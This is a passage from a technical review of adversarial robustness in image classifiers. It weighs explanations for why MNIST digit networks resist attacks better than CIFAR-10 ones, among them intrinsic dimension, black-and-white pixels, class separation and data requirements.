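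SVHN resisted these attacks better. To demonstrate a similar effect, Pfrommer and colleagues had to let the attacker use the components that hold the last 5% of the variance instead of the last 1%. They attribute this resistance to SVHN being more compressible, but did not test that explanation separately. Even if they are right, compressibility protected SVHN only against attacks restricted to such components. When attackers can use every direction, standard SVHN networks are about as easy to fool as CIFAR-10 networks.

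### Guarantees for compressed photographs

Some defences have a guarantee that holds whether or not the attacker knows about them. Randomized smoothing is one of the most widely used. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each class is chosen.

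Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label wins a share p of the votes, and the runner-up wins a share q. The answer then stays the same for every l2 change smaller than

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard normal distribution back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. In practice the shares come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

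More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, used compression to ease this conflict. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n directions has a typical length of σ√n. If a projection keeps only k of those directions, the noise that reaches the classifier has a typical length of σ√k. They kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel of CIFAR-10, which in theory allows √(1,024/200), or about 2.3, times as much noise in each direction for the same total length. In practice, around half that multiple worked well, which is only slightly more noise per direction than usual.

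In one comparison, each method had to reach a certified robust accuracy of at least 35% at an l2 radius of 1.0. An earlier smoothing method did this with about 50% clean accuracy, and the compressed version with about 65%. At very small radii the earlier method was better, because projection slightly reduced clean accuracy. This is good evidence that compression can help with photographs, but part of the benefit comes from removing noise that the defence itself added, and that part doesn't help a network with standard training.

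Pfrommer and colleagues added the noise after the projection and described the full set of changes that the guarantee covers. A change is covered if the part of it inside the kept subspace is shorter than the certified radius, no matter how long the part outside is.

They measured this improvement by the volume of the guaranteed region. With 450 components, the typical region for CIFAR-10 was 10¹²⁰² times as large as with ordinary smoothing, and clean accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. With 150 components, the region for SVHN was 10²⁷⁰² times as large, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.4%. These ratios are so large because volume multiplies across 3,072 dimensions. Widening the region in every direction by a factor of only 2.5 for CIFAR-10 or 7.6 for SVHN would produce the same increases.

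For CIFAR-10, the certified radius within the kept subspace was about the same as with ordinary smoothing, so nearly all the extra volume lies in the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues also tested attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a fixed total l-infinity budget and a separate limit on the l2 length of the change along the high-variance components. The table gives accuracy under attack.

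| l2 change allowed along high-variance components | Ordinary smoothing, total budget 8/255 | Ordinary smoothing, total budget 32/255 | Projected smoothing, either budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 20% | 35% |

The projected network's accuracy did not change with the total budget, because extra changes in the discarded directions never reached it. But an l2 change of 1.0 along the high-variance components reduced its accuracy from 79% to 35%. At the smaller total budget, this left it with almost no advantage over ordinary smoothing.

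### Sparse components and l-infinity attacks

Low dimension is a weaker defence when the attack is bounded in the l-infinity norm, because an attacker can change every pixel at once. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the part of the change that remains after projection can still have an l2 length of up to ε times a factor N. Awasthi and colleagues show that N lies between √k and √n for a projection from n dimensions to k, so N is between 14 and 32 when 200 of 1,024 dimensions are kept.

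Many subspaces cannot reach the lower limit. Suppose a projection keeps one component, the average brightness of a 1,024-pixel picture. An attacker who brightens every pixel by ε moves the picture by 32ε along that component, and the projection removes none of the change. If the projection kept a single pixel instead, only a change of ε would remain. Both projections keep one dimension, but the second component is sparse, meaning that it depends on few pixels.

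*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) reports that a 200-dimensional subspace per colour channel can capture most of the signal in CIFAR-10 with N well below 32. Ordinary principal components are chosen to maximise variance, not to keep N low, and in photographs the directions with the most variance are broad patterns of light that involve nearly every pixel.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary PCA (principal component analysis) with sparse PCA, which limits the pixel weights in each component. On MNIST, each sparse component used about 39 of the 784 pixels (5%). If the component's weights have a Euclidean length of 1, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the component's value by at most √39 × ε, or about 6.2ε. The limit is 28ε for a component of the same length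 spread evenly over all the pixels.

They kept 100 to 200 components and trained a small network on the results. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for ordinary and sparse PCA. The attacker had full access to the classifier, including the projection. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, accuracy on MNIST fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. Accuracy was also higher with sparse components under PGD and another many-step attack.

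The second dataset was a greyscale, two-class version of CIFAR-10 containing airplanes and frogs. Classifiers using sparse components were more robust there too, and keeping more components slightly reduced robustness for both kinds of PCA. But the advantage of sparse components was small under the Square attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. Some of the larger advantage under the other attacks could therefore come from gradients that were less useful to the attacker rather than from real robustness. Steunou and colleagues' results show that the choice of components matters, but they don't show whether either kind of compression is better than none, because every classifier in the study used a projection.

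### When compression makes digit networks worse

Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, found that projection can also make networks less robust. They built PCA into the first layer of networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the attacker's gradients passed through it, and widened the other layers to make up for the lost capacity. After adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, both clean accuracy and accuracy under 40 steps of PGD were substantially lower than without PCA.

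Their networks were weak even without PCA. The fully connected MNIST network had 66.4% accuracy on clean images and 49.8% under attack, far below the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, so the result may not carry over to better networks.

Rao and colleagues explain this by saying that PCA and adversarial training have conflicting aims, because PCA minimises the distance from the images to a flat surface, while adversarial training moves images away from the flat surfaces where the network's internal switches flip. But these are different surfaces, so the aims don't contradict each other. A likelier reason is that projection interferes with rounding each pixel to black or white, the special defence that MNIST allows against l-infinity attacks. After projection, each coordinate mixes changes from many pixels, so the network can no longer round each pixel separately.

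This would also explain why Bhagoji and colleagues saw an improvement. They used standard training, so projection removed fragile directions that their networks would otherwise have used. Adversarial training already makes a network rely less on those directions, so projection helps less and can still remove useful information.

### Compressible networks are a different matter

Singular values can describe both datasets and a network's weights. A layer is compressible if a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest, because discarding the small ones then loses little accuracy. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found that this compressibility makes networks easier to fool.

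A layer's weights can lengthen a perturbation by at most a factor equal to the layer's largest singular value. Suppose the squares of the singular values add up to 100. If the layer has 100 equal nonzero singular values, each is 1, and the weights can't lengthen any perturbation. If it has only four, each is 5, and a perturbation along any of the four corresponding directions becomes five times as long. Barsbey and colleagues extend this argument to networks with many layers and derive an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss.

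To test the idea, the researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and penalised the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which concentrates the weights in fewer directions. They rescaled the weights at every step to keep the sum of the squared weights fixed. The more compressible networks had much lower accuracy under attack. Adversarial perturbations lined up with the dominant directions of the weights and caused larger changes in the hidden layer. All the networks learned from the same digits, so their robustness differed without any change in the singular values of the data.

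The same pattern appeared in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it persisted under adversarial training. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single perturbation fools the network on many images. Making the weights larger made networks easier to fool, but did not make them more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples.

This is consistent with the benefits of projecting images. A projection has k singular values of exactly 1 and the rest are 0, so it never lengthens a perturbation. The danger arises when a layer puts the same total weight into fewer directions. Low-dimensional data might encourage that, since in Melamed and colleagues' model, training only adds multiples of the training images to the first layer's weights. If so, low-dimensional data would make digit networks easier to fool, contrary to the low-dimension explanation.

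Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, examined a third kind of spectrum, the variances of a network's hidden-layer responses across many images. They trained each layer separately, with a target for how far apart images of different classes should be compared with images of the same class. Under FGSM and random noise, these networks were more robust than networks with standard training. Their smallest variances also fell off faster, and their responses became lower-dimensional from layer to layer, as measured by the entropy

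H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is component i's share of the variance. Ten equal components give an entropy of 2.3, and a single dominant one gives nearly 0.

Ren and colleagues argue that a slowly falling spectrum makes a network fragile because it lets similar images produce very different responses. Low-dimensional responses may therefore accompany robustness, as a network can produce them by ignoring most changes to an image. Concentrated weights still reduce robustness because they amplify some of those changes. The evidence is only a correlation, since the new training method changed more than the spectrum. FGSM is also a weak test, especially for these networks, whose units can saturate and leave the attacker with tiny gradients.

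### Comparing digits with photographs

The measured benefits of compression are too small to account for the difference between the datasets. In tests by Bhagoji and colleagues, cutting the dimension nearly twentyfold roughly doubled the change needed to fool a neural network. MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ much less than that in how well they compress. Keeping 99% of the variance takes 331 components for MNIST and 620 for CIFAR-10, and the numbers are nearly equal at 90%. Yet in the FAB tests, fooling a network took changes five to eleven times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, depending on the norm.

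Steunou and colleagues compressed digits and photographs to the same range of dimensions, 100 to 200, and accuracy under attack was still lower overall on the photographs. The photographs had only two classes, airplanes and frogs, while the digits had ten, so a random guess was more likely to be right on the photographs. However, lower accuracy on unattacked photographs may explain some of the difference, and the photographs were in greyscale.

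A more direct test would project MNIST and CIFAR-10 onto the same number of components, train standard networks on both, and attack them with full knowledge of the projection. None of these studies did that. Photographs might gain more from compression than digits did, because their low-variance directions hold so much information about the class.

Prach and Lampert's experiment comes close to such a test for networks trained to be robust. They reduced CIFAR-10 to its first 512 components, leaving the photographs with fewer nonzero singular values than MNIST digits, which have more than 600. This made CIFAR-10 the lower-dimensional dataset by Kunhardt and colleagues' definition, but certified robust accuracy did not improve.

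## What else differs between digits and photographs?

Digits and photographs also differ in their pixel values, in the distance between their classes, and in how many images a classifier needs to become robust. The evidence is strongest for pixel values. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs towards the extremes in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43% to 79%. This helps explain why adversarial training works so well on digits, but not why digit networks are harder to fool after standard training.

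### Black and white pixels

If every pixel in an image is exactly 0 or 1, a classifier can undo small changes by first rounding each pixel to the nearer value. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most 0.3 leaves blank pixels (0) at 0.3 or below and inked pixels (1) at 0.7 or above, so rounding restores the original image. The same is true of any change smaller than 0.5 per pixel. The classifier is therefore exactly as accurate under such attacks as on clean images, whatever the images show.

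Rounding doesn't protect ordinary photographs. A pixel at 0.52 needs a change of only 0.03 to fall below the cut, and rounding then turns that change into a jump from 1 to 0. On digits, rounding gives less protection against l2 attacks, because an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Flipping four pixels takes an l2 change of about 1 (0.5 × √4), which is the average change that FAB needed to fool a standard MNIST network.

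Ding and colleagues tested how much pixel values matter by making digits less black and white and photographs more so. To smooth a digit, they blurred it by averaging over a small window, then kept the brighter of the blurred and original values at each pixel. The strokes stayed bright and gained a grey halo. To saturate a photograph, they replaced every pixel value x with

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

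Level p = 2 changes nothing, and an infinite p rounds every value to 0 or 1. At p = 16, a pixel at 0.51 moves to 0.81, so an attacker needs a change of more than 0.3 to push it past the midpoint, up from just over 0.01.

They trained new networks on each version and attacked the adversarially trained ones with PGD, using a budget of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
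|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Digits, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Digits, smoothed with window size 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Digits, smoothed with window size 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| Photographs, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| Photographs, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Photographs, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
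| Photographs, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, clean accuracy after standard training hardly changed, so the pictures stayed about as easy to recognise, but robust accuracy rose a great deal. At level 16, attacks changed the network's answer on fewer than 2% of photographs, and nearly all its errors under attack were on images it already got wrong without one.

If someone put a rounding step in front of the standard network trained on rounded photographs (the last row), it would keep its 80.3% accuracy under any l-infinity attack below 0.5. Its normalised robustness over the interval used in the 2021 study would be 1, the maximum, and higher than any digit network's in that study, although the pictures still show animals and vehicles. This works only if the attacker has to change the rounded picture, because an attacker who can change the original photograph can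 still push pixels across the rounding threshold.

Pictures of clothes show the same effect. Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to turn each Fashion-MNIST picture into a black and white outline. The outlines were harder to classify than the originals but much easier to defend. Standard training gave 88.3% clean accuracy on the outlines and 92.7% on the originals, while adversarial training gave 86.6% robust accuracy on the outlines and only 65.3% on the originals.

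### Did the number of dimensions change too?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that studies of input dimension often compare datasets whose pictures show different things, which makes the results hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same pictures. They did not measure the dimension of those versions, but it can partly be inferred from their method.

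Saturation at any finite level changes each pixel continuously and reversibly, so it can't alter the intrinsic dimension of a set of images, though it may alter estimates of it. The photographs at level 16 had as many independent ways of varying as the originals, yet adversarial training worked far better on them. Saturation also sharpens edges, which probably spreads the variance over more principal components. If so, the photographs became easier to defend even though they were harder to compress, which is the opposite of what the low-dimension explanation predicts.

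The result for the smoothed digits is more ambiguous. Blurring removes fine detail, so they probably compress better than the originals, and they were harder to defend. But the grey halos reach some border pixels that were blank in every original digit, which probably adds nonzero singular values. The smoothed digits were less robust, but they may also have had slightly more dimensions by Kunhardt and colleagues' definition.

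Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why robustness can change while the difficulty of the task doesn't. A reversible transformation of the data leaves the error rate of the best possible classifier unchanged, because a classifier can undo the transformation first. But the transformation can still change how far an attacker has to move an input to get it misclassified.

Suppose the d pixel values of an image are random, and its label depends on whether the first one is above one half. With an l-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can fool a perfect classifier only when the first value is within ε of one half, which is true of a share 2ε of images. That is about 6% at 8/255. A reversible map can rearrange the same images so that the label depends on the average pixel value instead, as in the bright-or-dark example. The share at risk is then at least

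1 − 1/(4dε²),

or about 92% for 3,072 pixel values. Both sets of images fill all 3,072 dimensions, and a perfect classifier exists for both.

Their other geometric suggestion is weaker because it compares CIFAR-10 to a ball too small to contain its photographs. They prove that images spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 are vulnerable to smaller l2 changes than images spread evenly through the cube, and propose that CIFAR-10 is more like the ball. Two random points in the ball are about 1.4 apart, compared with 22.6 in a cube of 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR-10 photographs typically lie about 14 from their average.

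### Do the limits on pixel values hold attackers back?

An attacker can move a mid-grey pixel up or down by ε, but can only raise a pixel at 0 and only lower a pixel at 1. Black and white images therefore leave the attacker half as much room in every pixel. These halvings multiply over a whole CIFAR-10 image, so the volume the attacker can search is about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times larger for the original photographs than for the same photographs with pixel values rounded to 0 or 1.

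To test whether this lack of room protected the networks, Ding and colleagues let PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1. Accuracy barely changed, staying at 95.1% on the original digits and falling from 79.7% to 79.4% on the rounded photographs. The largest drop was on rounded digits, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

The limits on pixel values do rule out some directions of attack. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) looked for perpendicular directions in which the shortest l2 move changes a network's answer, then measured how far an image must move in random directions between them before the answer changes. For CIFAR-10 networks, the answer changed within the valid pixel range in at least 40% of the sampled directions after standard training, and in at least 60% after adversarial training. In the remaining directions, a pixel reached its limit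 before the answer changed.

The two results are compatible, because an attacker needs only one direction that works and PGD is good at finding one. But Ding and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks, so their result doesn't show that the limits are irrelevant after standard training.

The whole explanation based on pixel values has the same gap, because standard training evidently doesn't teach a network to round pixels to black or white. When the standard MNIST network was attacked with PGD and FAB at a budget of 0.11, its accuracy fell to 2.4%, although rounding would have removed nearly all of a change that small. Kunhardt and colleagues also measured networks with standard training, and enlarging their digits had added grey at the edges of the strokes. Something else must have made their digit networks harder to fool, or black and white pixels must help in some way other than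 rounding.

### Distance between classes

Strong contrast could help by putting more distance between the classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier can then be perfectly accurate and withstand any change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the class of the nearest image in the dataset. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its original and more than r from any image in another class, so its label stays the same.

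They then searched each training set for the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. The last column shows how much of that distance a fixed budget of 0.031 covers.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Budget of 0.031 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 15% |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.180 | 17% |
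| SVHN | 0.094 | 33% |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images, one of them a duplicate with conflicting labels. The usual perturbation budgets are less than half the distance between classes for both MNIST (0.3 against 0.737) and CIFAR-10 (0.031 against 0.212), so a perfectly robust classifier exists for both sets of images. The proof does not cover new images, but Yang and colleagues found that the test images were also far from training images of other classes.

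Any two digits with different labels have at least one pixel that is mostly ink in one and mostly blank in the other, so a fixed budget is a smaller share of the separation for digits than for photographs. This could account for part of the measured difference in robustness. FAB needed an average l-infinity change of 0.066 for digits and 0.006 for photographs, an advantage of eleven to one for digits. Dividing these changes by the separations gives 9% and 3%, which reduces the advantage to about three to one.

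Class separation also fits the SVHN results better than intrinsic dimension does, because SVHN's classes are the closest together and standard networks trained on it are about as easy to fool as those trained on CIFAR-10. Singular values are computed without labels, so class separation is a competing explanation to the one based on dimension.

This measure is crude, however, because it depends on a single pair of images and on the one pixel in which they differ most. Ding and colleagues used average l2 distances to the nearest images of other classes instead of l-infinity distances, which they rejected because these are nearly always close to 1. Across their smoothed and saturated datasets, robust accuracy was generally higher where the l2 distances were larger.

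To test whether distance was the cause, they reduced the contrast of the original and the rounded digits until the classes were as close together as in the smoothed digits, at a distance of 6.85. Robust accuracy was then 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the original digits and 98.5% for the rounded ones. Distance alone can't explain that ordering, but rounding can. The reduced-contrast black and white digits still had only two pixel values, 0.79 apart, so a threshold halfway between them removes any change smaller than 0.395, which is more than the budget of 0.3.

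### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski, in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, propose a related measure called label sharpness. For a dataset with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, it is the largest value of

|y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images, where x₁ and x₂ are the images and y₁ and y₂ their labels. Pairs with the same label score zero, so label sharpness is 1 divided by the smallest l2 distance between images with different labels. If the closest such pair is 20 apart, the sharpness is 0.05. It is therefore another measure of class separation, in a different norm.

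They prove that with enough training data, a lower bound on the average change needed to fool a network is inversely proportional to the sharpness. Intrinsic dimension doesn't appear in this bound, though it does in their formula for ordinary test error. The proof assumes that a well-trained network's output changes no faster than the labels do. They establish this only for images like those in the dataset, and they note that this excludes adversarial images, so the proof is weakest for the images used in attacks.

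In experiments with six networks and eleven datasets, FGSM raised the loss more on datasets with sharper labels. The correlation ranged from 0.77 for one network at a budget of 1/255 to 0.18 for another at 8/255. The datasets included MNIST and CIFAR-10, but seven were of medical scans, whose labels were typically about 2.5 times as sharp as those of everyday images. A small tumour can change a scan's label without changing most of the image. The correlation may largely reflect the difference between medical scans and everyday images, so it is only indirect evidence about digits and photographs.

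### How many images does a robust classifier need?

Even if a robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10, adversarial training doesn't find it, partly because networks become much more robust on the photographs they train on than on new ones. One of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks correctly classified about 93% of attacked training photographs but only 43.5% of attacked test photographs. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the difference was two to three percentage points.

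*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains this with two models of data. The first has two Gaussian classes centred at +θ and −θ in d dimensions, where θ has length √d. The noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled image is then enough to build a classifier with 99% accuracy, by using the image itself as the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up all d coordinates.

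Under an l-infinity attack, the noise in the weights doesn't cancel. The attacker moves every coordinate in the direction that does the most damage, so every weight, including its noise, adds to the harm in proportion to its size. Suppose d is 3,072, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise is half of d^(1/4), or 3.7. A change of about 0.33 per coordinate reduces the average score of the one-image classifier to zero, while a classifier that uses θ itself withstands changes of up to 1 on average.

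Training on more images averages the noise out of the weights. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a robust classifier needs roughly ε²√d images, and that no learning method can succeed with far fewer. The number of images needed therefore grows with d, which counts directions with equal noise. The closest equivalent in real data is the participation ratio, which is higher for digits than for photographs, so this result doesn't support the low-dimension explanation.

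The second model resembles MNIST. Every pixel is −1 or +1, and each class has a typical pattern that each pixel matches with a probability slightly above one half. As in the first model, one training image is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 needs only one training image to withstand any change to each pixel of less than 1, half the range between black and white.

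The two models have the same number of dimensions, with variance spread almost evenly over all of them. They are about equally easy to learn when there is no attacker. One is much easier to defend only because of its distribution of pixel values.

Experiments on real images agree with this. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer that cuts off small pixel values, and the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, even with standard training, the new layer brought robustness close to the best then available. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

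Pixel values don't fully explain the difference in data needs. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on MNIST stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising when they had used all the photographs. Digits and photographs differed in how much they gained from more data even after every pixel value was rounded to black or white. Intrinsic dimension may contribute, since Prach and Lampert proved that the number of images needed to guarantee a robust nearest-neighbour classifier grows exponentially with it.

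Extra photographs improve robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images to train the network that holds the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy, about 74%. They estimate from the trend across networks of many sizes that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. They also estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

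### Is a budget of 0.3 too large for digits?

A network that gives the same answer for every perturbation within the budget is right only if the picture still shows the same thing. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that many MNIST digits can be turned into different digits within the usual budget. They altered digits until people read them differently, then checked whether the networks' answers changed too.

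For each of 100 random test digits, the researchers' program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

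| l-infinity budget | Method | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

All the human evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

At a budget of 0.3, a standard network's labels matched people's new labels on 33% of the successful changes, while an adversarially trained network's matched on none. The more robust a network was by the usual measure, the more often it kept the old label, even among networks trained with budgets below 0.1.

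Rounding is a simple explanation for this failure. If a network rounds its pixels, a new stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.3 disappears, but a person can still see it. Tramèr and colleagues give the similar example of counting the pixels above one half. This count is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST image shows an 8, and it still works when pixels change by up to 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 that way.

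A mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent the problem. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. It matched people's labels on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right after the digit has changed.

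If an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can turn 21% of digits into other digits, a classifier that labels digits as people do would keep the original label on at most 79% of them, give or take about four points because the sample is small. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues score 89% and 95% at that budget, so some of their robustness must consist of keeping the original label on images that have become other digits.

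Attacks can also change what people see in photographs, even at the much smaller budget customary for them, though apparently less often. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fitted their original label. This figure isn't directly comparable with Tramèr and colleagues' percentage, because the CIFAR-10 attacks were designed to fool a network, while Tramèr and colleagues aimed to fool people. A deliberate attempt to change what people see might succeed on more photographs.

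The usual budgets therefore make adversarially trained digit networks look more robust than they are. They matter little for the gap between digit and photograph networks after standard training, which appears at budgets far below 0.3, where changes are too faint to draw a convincing new stroke.
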